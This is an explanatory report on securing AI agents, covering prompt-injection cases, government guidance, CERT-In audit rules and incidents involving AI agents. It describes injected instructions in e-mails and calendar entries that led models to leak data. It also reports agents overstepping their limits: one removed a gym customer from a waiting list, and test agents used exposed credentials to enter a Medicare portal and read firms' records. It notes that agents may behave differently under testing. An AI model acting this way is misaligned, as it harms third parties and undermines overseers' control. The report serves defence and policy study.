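Developers try to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritize the real ones, or mark outside content as data. According to David C., Microsoft found that marking can make injection harder. Attacks on commercial products have still succeeded. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and that hidden instructions in an e-mail compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research.

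Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote that there was "no single bullet proof solution" for evasion attacks, among which it counts prompt injection hidden in outside content. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes a blunter assessment from the security specialist Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

These cases show that prompt injection works against real products, but not how often it succeeds. Neither David C nor the May 2026 guide gives a failure rate for any defence, so the bank cannot estimate its risk from either source.

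As with poisoned documents, a good filter mainly forces the attacker to try more often. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injected e-mails, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of *n* e-mails succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 e-mails, that is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Sending 300 e-mails costs a fraudster almost nothing. A real attacker could also learn from each failure and change the wording, but each failure gives the bank a chance to notice the attack.

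The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters that look for injected instructions, but describe input controls in general as only a partial remedy. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The bank can still use a filter to reduce successful attacks, as long as one e-mail getting through wouldn't be a disaster.

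### One e-mail and two sets of permissions

A fraudster e-mails the bank's service mailbox to ask about opening hours. The e-mail also contains a hidden instruction to collect customers' account details and send them to an outside address. The filter misses the instruction, and the model follows it.

With wide permissions, the assistant has a permanent password for all 200,000 customer records and can send e-mail to anyone. With narrow permissions, it has no access to accounts while it handles outside e-mail, and can only look up public information and reply to the sender. The database and the mail server enforce these limits, so the model cannot change them.

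| Step | Wide permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the e-mail | It follows the hidden instruction | It follows the hidden instruction |
| It requests customer records | The database accepts the password and returns the records | The database refuses |
| It tries to send an e-mail to the outside address | The mail server sends the records | The mail server refuses, and the message contains no records anyway |
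| The bank checks its logs | The requests may look like the assistant's normal work | Two refused requests stand out |
| Possible damage | The fraudster obtains up to 200,000 customers' details | The fraudster receives an odd reply |

The model followed the instruction in both cases, so the narrow permissions limited the damage but didn't fix the flaw. They also made the attack easier to spot. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works.

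The narrow permissions follow a rule that David C takes from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to read the bank's accounts, so the assistant should not be able to read them while it processes a stranger's e-mail.

The rule is harder to apply when a customer brings in someone else's document. Suppose Anna logs in and uploads a payslip in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction. The assistant can see only Anna's account and reply only to her, so it can't send other people's data to the fraudster. But it could still tell Anna to call the fraudster's fake hotline. Under a strict version of the rule, the assistant would lose access to Anna's account as soon as it opened the payslip, so it could no longer compare her salary with the payments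 she received.

One solution is to have a model without any tools read the payslip and return only the salary. An ordinary program then checks that the result is a number before passing it to the assistant. This prevents instructions in the payslip from reaching the assistant, though the number may still be false. The approach fits the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use separate agents for different functions and to control what passes between them. It works well for a salary, but not for a letter of complaint that the assistant has to understand in full.

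### The German and French paper on zero trust

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI had already recommended limiting access for such systems. Their joint paper appeared on 11 August 2025, according to ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications*. It applies zero trust, an approach in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to act, even inside the organisation's own network. The bank's database would therefore check each request from the assistant, even though the assistant runs on a server in the same building.

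The paper has six principles, which Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, lists as:

- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on inputs and outputs
- sandboxing, which means running a system in an isolated environment
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence
- awareness.

The principles are voluntary and don't prescribe particular technologies. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a talk for the BSI, Kühn (2025) warned against blind trust in a model's outputs and advised against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. According to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), the agencies accept that some risk may remain even if an organisation follows all the principles.

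The German and French agencies seem more willing than the Five Eyes agencies to let language models take part in important decisions. ANSSI's short summary of the paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), recommends that people supervise critical decisions. The Five Eyes agencies also call for human approval, but advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

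### More than 100 practices, in four stages

The May 2026 guide contains more than 100 recommended practices for the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. Its sections on design and development are mainly for developers, and those on deployment and operation are for vendors and the organisations that run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the following, among other things:

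- Design: Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of trusted agents, and build in ways for people to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.
- Development: Developers should test agents in simulated environments and try to make them misbehave. They should restrict agents to approved tools and prevent them from changing their own privileges.
- Deployment: Organisations should start with limited access, set explicit prohibitions, and make agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Agents should not be able to write to logs.
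- Operation: Organisations should monitor tool calls and internal steps as well as final answers, limit the resources an agent can use, and issue credentials for privileged actions only when the agent needs them.

Some of these practices address the guide's own examples. The patching agent could not have deleted the firewall logs without write access to them. The agencies also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

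The agencies also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If the bank's assistant had two currency converters to choose from, a malicious one could gain an advantage through a description that called it the most accurate and trusted. The agencies therefore advise organisations to use a standard, neutral format for all tool descriptions.

The practices on identity and access work best together. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to change her telephone number:

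1. The assistant sends the request to a central policy server and proves its identity with a private key.
2. The server checks that the assistant is in the registry, that its role includes changing contact details, and that Anna is logged in.
3. The server issues a credential for this one change to Anna's record, which expires after a few minutes.
4. The assistant uses the credential to make the change, and the database records it.

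An attacker who steals the credential an hour later cannot use it, whereas a permanent password would have let them change any customer's number. But if the request came from the hidden text in Anna's payslip, every check still succeeds, because the assistant is in the registry, its role includes the change, and Anna is logged in. The server can verify which agent made the request and whose account it concerns, but not whether Anna wanted the change.

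The guide doesn't rank its practices, although some are stronger against injection than others. The agencies suggest that agents consider how trustworthy a data source is, and that a second agent check new tasks against policy. Both measures rely on models, which an attacker may also be able to fool. A second agent would be safer if it saw only the proposed action, not the e-mail that prompted it. David C puts more emphasis on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on which records the database returns. A bank with limited time should probably start with those safeguards.

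### Whether people can approve every important step

Anna could stop the false change if the bank asked her to confirm it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest that several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions should need a person's approval as well.

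The obvious objection to having employees check every change is that an agent is useful because it can work faster than people and without waiting for them. The agencies warn that agents can "outpace human monitoring capability". If the bank's assistant made 2,000 changes a day and an employee needed two minutes to check each one, the checks would take about 67 hours a day, enough work for nine full-time employees. The bank might reasonably decide that the assistant was no longer worth using.

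Approval is much more practical if the bank limits it to the riskiest actions. If 5% of the changes need approval, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes a day. The agencies support this by advising organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. But in the section on design, they also list "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps" without limiting it to important decisions. A bank that followed that advice literally would again need at least nine employees for the checks, since an agent may make several decisions for each change.

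Customers can do some of the checking. If customers have to confirm any new telephone number in the bank's app, each person checks only a few requests, however many the assistant handles. The app must show the change that the database is about to make, not the assistant's description of it, because a manipulated assistant could describe a new telephone number as a routine update. Employees who approve actions also need to see the actual change, and they may stop reading carefully after approving 99 harmless requests in a row.

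The agencies' broader answer is to deploy agents gradually. An organisation starts an agent with restricted access, gives it more independence as it proves reliable, and takes that independence away if it fails. The bank could first let the assistant draft replies for employees to send, then let it send routine replies itself, and only later let it change contact details. Employees would spend less time on approvals as they stopped checking the tasks the assistant did well.

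This works reasonably well for ordinary mistakes if the trial is large enough. If employees check 3,000 typical changes and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At 2,000 changes a day, that could mean up to two errors a day. The bank might accept this for newsletter preferences, but not for the phone numbers it sends security codes to.

A successful trial is much weaker evidence of safety from attack. A fraudster has little reason to attack an assistant that can only give out opening hours, and may wait until the assistant can access accounts. The agencies want organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's autonomy, but warn that agents may behave differently during testing. They describe reliable validation of agents' security as "nearly impossible" given the current gaps in evaluation methods. A good record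 can therefore justify reducing the bank's routine checks, but not giving the assistant access to all customers' accounts.

### Low-risk tasks and critical infrastructure

The guide's strongest advice is in its introduction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

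The advice on access follows from the weakness of the defences against prompt injection. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guide. The same introduction says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", and CISA used similar language when it announced the guide. The agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which agents should never carry out if organisations follow the advice on tasks.

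One way to reconcile these passages is to distinguish the organisation from the task. A power company is critical infrastructure, but an agent that sorts its job applications cannot cause a blackout. But this reading doesn't cover agents that support mission-critical work.

It seems more likely that the agencies mean the limit to be temporary. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. They also tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But they don't define low risk or say what evidence would justify moving to riskier tasks. They also don't say whether an operator that already uses an agent for a sensitive task should withdraw it.

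A strict reading would rule out much of what the bank's assistant does. Account balances are sensitive, so the assistant could answer questions about opening hours but not about a customer's money. A web page could give the opening hours without an agent. The agencies encourage organisations to consider such alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. The tasks they consider safe enough for agents are therefore often ones that simpler software can handle, while agents are most useful for loosely defined work that is harder to check.

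## Advisories issued after AI agents exceeded their tasks

In the Australian gym case of August 2026, an AI assistant booked a class too early and took another customer off a waiting list. Booking a gym class seems like the kind of low-risk task that the Five Eyes agencies recommend for agents. In October, India's CERT-In reported that agents under evaluation had read the records of Indian organisations. Most guidance on AI security tells readers to ask who might attack a system and why, which is of little help in these cases because neither involved an attacker.

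### The gym booking

In its notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) links the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent uses a loophole to technically achieve its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The user had not explicitly approved removing another customer, and the agent could not reverse the removal. ASD adds that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and an agent's ability to exploit software flaws make such actions more likely.

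ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks probably wouldn't have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class was low-risk for the user. The other customer was harmed, and had no say in what the agent could do. For the advice to help, users would have to consider what an agent might do to other people as well as to them. ASD's advice to review an agent's actions, especially where other users may be affected, is more useful here. It works only if the assistant shows each step before taking it, because a user who sees only "class booked" has no reason to object.

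The gym was in a better position to prevent the damage. ASD warns organisations with online services that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and at scale. It tells website developers to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to authenticate users properly. But authentication only confirms who is making a request, so the booking system also has to check whether that person may make the change. A system that rejects every early booking and every attempt to alter someone else's place would stop both a cheating member and an assistant.

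### The Medicare portal and the alert on misalignment

A more serious Australian case became public in September. In June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines had entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names but no personal data, which the portal doesn't hold.

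OpenAI noticed the activity in August, while looking for misaligned behaviour by its models. It told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a public mailbox for disclosures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and how the company had made contact. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough, according to ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026). GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) notes that the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government entities after the incident.

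After the gym notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued an alert devoted to misalignment, which is when a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, offers mitigation advice and guidance on secure AI practices. When ASD issues an alert about a flaw in commercial software, readers can usually respond by installing a patch. But a health department that uses an OpenAI model can only secure its own systems and limit its own agents, because only OpenAI can correct the model.

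### What CERT-In reported in October

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, and rated it critical. The advisory covers a criminal campaign and unauthorised access by agents that AI companies were testing.

Several AI model providers voluntarily told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They used credentials and connection settings exposed in application configurations and public code repositories, or available through cloud roles with too many permissions. CERT-In also saw agents recover the same exposed credential and reuse it in separate operations.

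The providers discovered all of this in internal reviews. None of the affected organisations had detected the access. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says "most" had not, but CERT-In's text is clear that none had. CERT-In's account of these incidents doesn't name the providers or the organisations, or give the number of cases.

The criminal campaign was quite different:

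| | Agents under evaluation | Criminal campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | AI model providers | Criminals with publicly available hacking tools built on AI |
| Aim | A research or evaluation task, which the agents exceeded | Money |
| What happened | Agents read business records | Intruders went from first access to final impact in a few hours instead of days |
| Who discovered it | The providers, in internal reviews | CERT-In, by searching for intruders |
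| Repeat incidents | Agents reused exposed credentials | Criminals returned within days to victims that had fixed only some weaknesses, and attacked on a larger scale |

CERT-In's finding about speed comes from the criminal campaign, so it doesn't show how fast the providers' agents worked. CERT-In also doesn't report that those agents stole money or disrupted any systems.

The incidents shared ordinary security lapses. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that these included passwords and keys in source code, forgotten test interfaces still open to the internet, payment keys stored in plain text, and cloud roles with excessive permissions. Some organisations had also left administrative pages online with weak passwords or without multi-factor authentication.

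### The recommendations

CERT-In's advice to organisations, which ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) gives almost in full, begins with the baseline measures in its blueprint of May 2026. It then asks them to take the following steps:

- Credentials: Search source code and its earlier versions, configuration files, client applications and cloud storage for exposed credentials. Replace any that turn up, purge them from the code's history and check the fix from outside. Scan all new code for secrets.
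- Interfaces: Keep a complete inventory of APIs and shut down the unused ones. Take administrative interfaces off the internet, require multi-factor authentication for administrators and patch exposed software without delay.
- Permissions: Apply least privilege in the cloud, keep privileged keys out of software that runs on users' devices, and test what an anonymous visitor can read and change.
- Detection: Set alerts for bursts of requests, bulk reads and automated registrations. Keep logs for at least 180 days.
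- Recovery: After any exposure of credentials or confirmed access, treat the systems as compromised until a forensic examination clears them. Retest after the repair, and expect new attempts within days to weeks.
- In-house agents: Give each run its own short-lived identity with least privilege, restrict its connections to the destinations it needs, and keep a tamper-resistant log of its actions.

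Financial companies should also adopt the payment safeguards from an earlier advisory. According to Mint, CERT-In separately advises AI developers, research laboratories and evaluation agencies to isolate their tests and to use synthetic targets and test credentials instead of production data.

The instruction to search earlier versions of the code is easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer at the bank publishes a tool on Monday with the database password in it, then deletes the password on Tuesday. The repository still holds Monday's version, and anyone can read it. Purging that version helps, but someone may already have copied the password, so the bank has to issue a new one and cancel the old one.

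### Why the organisations noticed nothing

An intruder with a valid password looks like a legitimate user. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that such access sets off no alarms. He sells security products, but the explanation is plausible.

Suppose the bank's assistant normally looks up about 2,000 customer records a day, give or take 200. Someone else's test agent finds the assistant's key and reads 50 records. The day's total rises by 2.5%, which is within the normal variation. CERT-In's recommended alert for bulk reads would catch an agent that copied the whole database, but probably not this one. The bank would have a better chance of catching it if it also checked where each request came from, since the assistant's key should never be used outside the bank's network. It could also leave a decoy password in its code that no real program uses, and treat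 any attempt to log in with it as an intrusion.

Without knowing how many incidents there were, it is hard to say how bad the organisations' detection was. Organisations that detect 63% of such intrusions would still miss three out of three about one time in twenty. To be equally likely to miss all of 30 incidents, they would need a detection rate below about 10%. The problem extends beyond India. OpenAI says its agents have affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or in other ways, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Early Edition* (2026).

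Organisations also fail to notice threats other than AI agents. In the year to June 2026, the ACSC notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, nearly 80% more than the year before, ABC Color reports. Some may already have known, but the figure suggests that organisations often rely on outsiders for warnings. In the test agents' case, the company that caused the incident had to give the warning.

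Such warnings can come late, which makes CERT-In's advice on logs more important. OpenAI's e-mail came between 72 and 101 days after the agent accessed the Medicare portal, depending on the date of the access in June. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of its own to compare with OpenAI's account. If it kept them for 180 days, it could check which files the agent opened and whether anyone else had got in the same way.

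### Threat lists that assume an attacker

Earlier guidance mostly starts from an adversary. Among the threats in the January 2024 guide for users of AI, hallucination is the clearest exception.

The May 2026 guide to agents includes behaviour risks and tells organisations to put reversibility and containing risk before efficiency, as Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* explains. But this advice is for organisations that build or run agents. The gym had not deployed the assistant that altered its bookings, and the Indian organisations had not deployed the agents that read their records.

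The Australian Signals Directorate refers readers of the gym notice to *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which has the same gap. It recommends that each organisation make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors who use AI and from the organisation's own use of AI. Another company's test agent fits neither category, so an organisation might have no one accountable for that risk.

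Organisations tend to protect the systems an attacker would most want. By that standard, a portal with aggregate statistics on medicines needs little protection, because a criminal could hardly sell the data, but it was an obvious destination for an agent looking for figures on medicine spending. When an organisation ranks its systems for protection, it should therefore also consider which questions their data could answer.

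The usual signs of a break-in may also be missing. A ransomware gang reveals itself by demanding money, and stolen customer data may turn up for sale. An agent that reads a few records to complete a test leaves neither sign. The gym's customers could at least have noticed a missing place on the waiting list.

An incident without an attacker is easier to deal with in one respect. The company that ran the agent can use its logs to tell the victim which records the agent read, and can delete any copies, which a victim can't expect of a criminal. But the company has to know whom to contact, and OpenAI's e-mail to a public mailbox suggests that this had not been settled. National response teams already act as contact points for foreign teams, and could do the same for AI developers. Their guidance could give developers an address and a deadline for reporting incidents. Reporting rules for victims,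 such as CERT-In's six-hour deadline, are no substitute, because an organisation can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about.

A voluntary system also depends on whether developers are willing to report incidents. ASPI's digest reports that experts and the Australian government are unsure whether existing computer-crime laws cover AI agents, and a government taskforce is examining whether the Medicare incident involved an offence. A developer that fears prosecution might disclose less or wait longer to report. A national team could reduce that risk by stating in advance how it will use the information it receives.

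### The case for ordinary cyber hygiene

CERT-In's finding about conventional weaknesses supports the view that organisations need to follow existing security advice, and that new guidance on misaligned agents might even distract them. If exposed passwords and excessive permissions were behind every incident, ordinary cyber hygiene, such as patches, access controls and safe storage of passwords, would have prevented most of the harm.

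Australian authorities have largely emphasised basic security. On 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that organisations with mature security practices remained significantly more resilient as attackers' tools evolved. On 24 July, after an earlier incident with agents, it again called for strong fundamentals, together with governance and oversight (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The government has also told its agencies to fix their basic security before buying the most advanced AI, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The law firm HSF Kramer's newsletter *Cyber Security* (2026) likewise argues against losing sight of the fundamentals, although it also quotes OpenAI's description of the Medicare case as a "new kind of cyber incident".

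The hygiene view is mostly right about prevention. A cancelled password is useless to both criminals and test agents, so the bank doesn't need to know which of them found it. Suppose the bank has 200 keys, each with an independent 1% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is 87%. If better habits cut the risk for each key to 0.1%, that chance falls to 18%, a reduction that few measures aimed specifically at AI agents are likely to match.

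But 18% is still a lot if someone is constantly looking for the exposed key. According to Mint, CERT-In found that agents exploited such gaps faster, more thoroughly and on a larger scale than human attackers. A mistake that once might have gone unnoticed for years is now more likely to lead to an intrusion. The bank also has to limit what each key can open and notice when someone misuses one. Hygiene in the broad sense includes both, but an organisation can follow all the advice on passwords and patches and still be unable to recognise an intruder using a valid key.

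The hygiene view also leaves most of the work to the victims. Thousands of organisations would have to find every exposed key, whereas a few developers could keep their test agents away from live systems. CERT-In is right to address both groups, since its advice to developers would probably have prevented the disclosed incidents even if the Indian organisations had changed nothing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CISA, NSA and a US Commerce Department centre issued voluntary guidance on test environments to developers of the most advanced models in October 2026, and wrote that the summer's incidents raised "novel considerations" as well as confirming traditional security principles.

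The bank cannot count on every developer to follow voluntary advice, so it should check whether its own monitoring works. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix suggested to Business Standard that companies ask for evidence that a product can detect the misuse of a valid credential. The bank can get that evidence with a simple test. An employee uses a real key from an unfamiliar computer to read 50 dummy records, without warning the security team, and the bank measures how long it takes for anyone to ask about it.

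## India's AI security audit guidelines

The bank can run that test itself, but its customers and regulators would have to take its word for the result. An independent auditor could give them better evidence. On 4 November 2026, less than three weeks after its advisory on test agents, CERT-In published 107 pages of guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. The guidelines are more specific than most national guidance about who should check what, and how often, but much less clear about what happens to a company that ignores them.

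### The blueprint of May 2026

CERT-In had already recommended some of this in the one chapter of its 25 May blueprint that covers an organisation's own AI. According to JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, the blueprint advises organisations to set rules for which AI they use and who approves it, assess the risks, make someone accountable, and have the systems audited by firms on CERT-In's approved panel. CERT-In also wants them to assess their suppliers and put security terms in contracts, according to Mondaq.

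A bank that followed this advice would know who had approved its chat assistant, but not how thorough the audit should be or whether a tool that summarises complaints needs the same audit as an agent that changes customers' records. The November guidelines specify both.

### Which systems count

The guidelines apply to AI that an organisation builds, buys or rents. The Legal 500 points out that they also cover companies that use a vendor's model through an API. The guidelines therefore cover both the bank's assistant, which uses a model trained by a vendor, and the fraud classifier that the bank trained itself.

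CERT-In excludes automation that follows fixed rules and involves no statistical learning. If the bank holds every transfer above a certain amount for a day, that rule needs no AI audit. CERT-In also treats academic research differently from systems that enter a pilot or production. A trial with 50 real customers may therefore bring a system into scope before the bank considers it launched.

### Eight scores and four tiers

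The organisation scores each system from one to four on eight risk factors, including how serious the possible harm is, how easily it could be reversed, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects, how exposed it is, and how well it can be assessed. The combined score puts the system in one of four tiers: low, moderate, high or critical.

The scores measure inherent risk, which is the risk before the organisation's safeguards. Suppose two banks run the same assistant on the same data, but one filters every e-mail for injected instructions and the other has no filter. Both assistants get the same initial score, because having a control does not automatically justify a lower tier.

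The more careful bank, which has paid for a filter, still faces the same audit because the auditor has to find out whether the filter works. If the bank could lower its tier by pointing to the filter, it might avoid the audit that would have shown the filter to be useless.

CERT-In also says that missing information is not in itself a reason for a low score, which matters for models whose developers disclose little. The bank cannot rate its assistant as harmless just because the vendor has never mentioned poisoned training data.

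### What raises a tier whatever the score

A combined score can hide one serious danger among several minor ones. Suppose an agent that restarts the bank's servers gets a four for possible harm and a one for each of the other seven factors. A plain average would be about 1.4, close to the minimum, even though the agent could shut down the bank.

CERT-In therefore lists characteristics that put a system in a higher tier regardless of its score. One is privileged access to production environments, the live systems a business runs on. Another is the lack of a reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state. The table applies these two characteristics to three versions of the bank's assistant.

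| | Reads the logged-in customer's account | Can also write to the live customer database | Can write, and the database keeps no old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access to production? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop, roll back or make safe? | No: the bank can switch it off, and there are no changes to undo | No, if the bank has tested how to restore old records | Yes: the bank can switch it off but cannot undo its changes |
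| Tier | Depends on the eight scores | Higher, whatever the scores | Higher, for two reasons |

The first version could still reach a high tier through its scores, since account balances are sensitive and the bank has 200,000 customers. The triggers matter most for a system that would otherwise count as low-risk, because a trigger means it needs an outside auditor.

"Privileged" is open to interpretation. An assistant that can read every customer's record but change none might well count as privileged, while one that can change only the logged-in customer's telephone number might not. The bank should write down the reasons for its classification, because an auditor may disagree.

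The trigger gives the bank a good reason to limit the assistant's permissions. Requiring an employee to approve each change adds a control, but the assistant still has privileged access if it holds the database password. The bank can argue that the assistant has no such access if it can only submit requests and a separate program makes each change after the customer confirms it.

### Nine audit domains

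An auditor examines the system in nine domains. The questions in the table are examples of what an auditor might ask the bank.

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who decided to give the assistant access to accounts? |
| Data lifecycle, quality and privacy | Which customer chats went into the last training run, and did anyone remove the account numbers? |
| Model risk management | Who tested this version before release? |
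| Ethics, bias and fairness | Does the fraud classifier block more genuine messages in Hindi than in English? |
| Explainability and transparency | Can the bank tell a customer why it blocked her message? |
| Security and resilience against attacks | How many of 500 injected instructions did the assistant follow? |
| Continuous monitoring and model drift | How soon would anyone notice that the classifier was missing twice as many scams? |
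| Human oversight | Who can stop the assistant, and when did they last try? |
| Third-party and supply-chain assurance | Does the vendor have to warn the bank before it changes the model? |

Training data, configurations, prompts and later changes should be traceable, and someone outside the team should be able to verify them, according to The Indian Express. If a customer complains in October about an answer from June, the bank should be able to find the prompt and model version that produced it. Hindustan Times reports that every organisation with AI in production must also keep an AI bill of materials, with more detail for complex or risky systems.

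The guidelines add checks for generative AI and agents, including prompt injection, each tool's permissions, and the points at which a person must approve an action. Organisations that use generative AI also need a policy against deepfakes of real people who have not consented, and must label AI-generated media with its origin. Those two requirements protect the public from the system's output but do little to protect the system from attack.

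Fairness and explainability likewise go well beyond security. In The Quint, the cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee writes that auditing them takes statisticians and domain experts as well as penetration testers. He adds that large language models cannot give full explanations of their outputs, so behavioural tests and decision logs should be enough for routine uses. He wants a far higher standard where AI affects a loan, a job or a welfare benefit.

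The guidelines cover so many areas that an auditor who has ten days for the bank's assistant and divides them equally would spend little more than one on security. CERT-In includes so much because it considers neither ethical principles nor conventional security controls enough on their own. This breadth is sensible for a classifier that can wrongly block a customer's messages, but the auditor should still spend most of the time on whatever could do the most damage.

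### The audit for each tier

Press accounts disagree about whether audits of low-risk systems have to cover all nine domains. Aryan's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, published on the evening the guidelines came out, says companies should audit all nine whatever their risk category. Bhattacharjee writes that audits of low-risk systems need to cover only governance and security, and that all nine apply from the moderate tier up.

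The table follows Bhattacharjee's version, which is more likely to be right. It gives a separate rule for each level and fits the much lighter review that CERT-In allows for low-risk systems. The Legal 500 also says that the depth of the assessment depends on the tier, but that could also mean a brief look at all nine.

| Tier | Who checks | What the check involves | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation | A self-assessment or basic internal review | Governance and security |
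| Moderate | An auditor from CERT-In's panel, at least once a year | More formal documentation | All nine |
| High | An auditor from the panel | A fuller assessment of risks and impact, and security tests | All nine |
| Critical | An auditor from the panel | The most intensive checks, with continuous monitoring and a yearly red-team exercise, in which testers attack the system as a real intruder would | All nine |

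Bhattacharjee adds that audits should happen every six months where the risk warrants it. If the auditor finds two or more critical problems or gives an unsatisfactory opinion, the organisation needs a new audit within three months. Small companies can use a simplified assessment for low-risk systems, but CERT-In makes no allowance for them in the high and critical tiers. A start-up with five employees and an agent that can move customers' money would face the same audit as the bank, which is reasonable because its customers could lose just as much.

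If the bank retrains its assistant on new transcripts each month, a yearly audit covers only one version in twelve. According to Aryan's *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies*, CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 also call for an audit after every major change, such as an overhaul or a configuration change that affects sensitive data. The bank would need twelve audits a year if every retraining counted as a major change. If none did, someone could poison the transcripts a week after an audit, and the next audit would be most of a year away. Continuous monitoring covers some of this gap, but it is mandatory only for critical systems.

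### Whom the guidelines bind

According to both Mint and Bhattacharjee, the guidelines bind only the auditors on CERT-In's panel. CERT-In cites no legal provision, start date or penalty for them, but a company might easily take them for law because CERT-In often words them as obligations.

The contrast with the general audit guidelines of July 2025 supports this reading. CERT-In cited section 70B of the Information Technology Act and the rules made under it in those guidelines, and declared them binding on its approved auditors and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions". The Legal 500 found no equivalent statement in the November document and considers it premature to treat every measure in it as enforceable.

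CERT-In has the power to issue guidelines, which JSA also traces to section 70B, so the missing citation doesn't make the November document improper. But without one, a company accused of breaking a rule about red-team exercises could reasonably ask which law made it a rule.

An official with direct knowledge of the matter told Mint that the guidelines "are for auditors to use" when they examine AI systems at large companies. Whether any of this should become law was "a completely separate matter", which the IT ministry was discussing with industry. The official also said the standards match those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

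Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that the approach was nothing new and that non-binding guidelines generally have little effect on an industry. That is a fair general point, but the official had described a security audit as something a large company has to pass, so the guidelines could affect companies they do not legally bind.

### How an audit can enforce guidance

For the bank, this could work as follows:

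1. The Reserve Bank of India requires the bank to have its security audited by a firm on CERT-In's panel. Mondaq notes that companies under the securities regulator, SEBI, have the same duty.
2. The auditor applies CERT-In's guidelines and checks the tier that the bank chose for its assistant. If the auditor rates the risk higher, the auditor's rating counts.
3. The auditor finds that the assistant follows injected instructions and that nobody can undo its changes, and classes both problems as critical.
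4. The bank needs a new audit within three months. In the meantime, it may have to explain the bad report to its regulator.

The Reserve Bank compels the bank to comply and CERT-In decides what the auditor checks, so CERT-In never has to fine the bank itself. CERT-In can also add checks as new attacks appear, which is much faster than changing a law.

The July 2025 guidelines make it harder for an audited company to influence the result. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the outcome, and CERT-In discourages audits that rely only on automated tools. If a company withholds a system that the audit should cover, the auditor must record this and the reason, and report it to CERT-In, according to Aryan. A company that developed an application without any secure design practices may not get an audit. The auditor should tell the company so in writing and send CERT-In a copy.

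It is less clear whether companies without such a regulator must have an audit. Aryan reported in July 2025 that CERT-In had made a yearly outside audit mandatory for all public and private organisations with digital systems, the first such order for the private sector. Mondaq describes a narrower scope that covers organisations required by other rules to have an audit and those that choose to have one.

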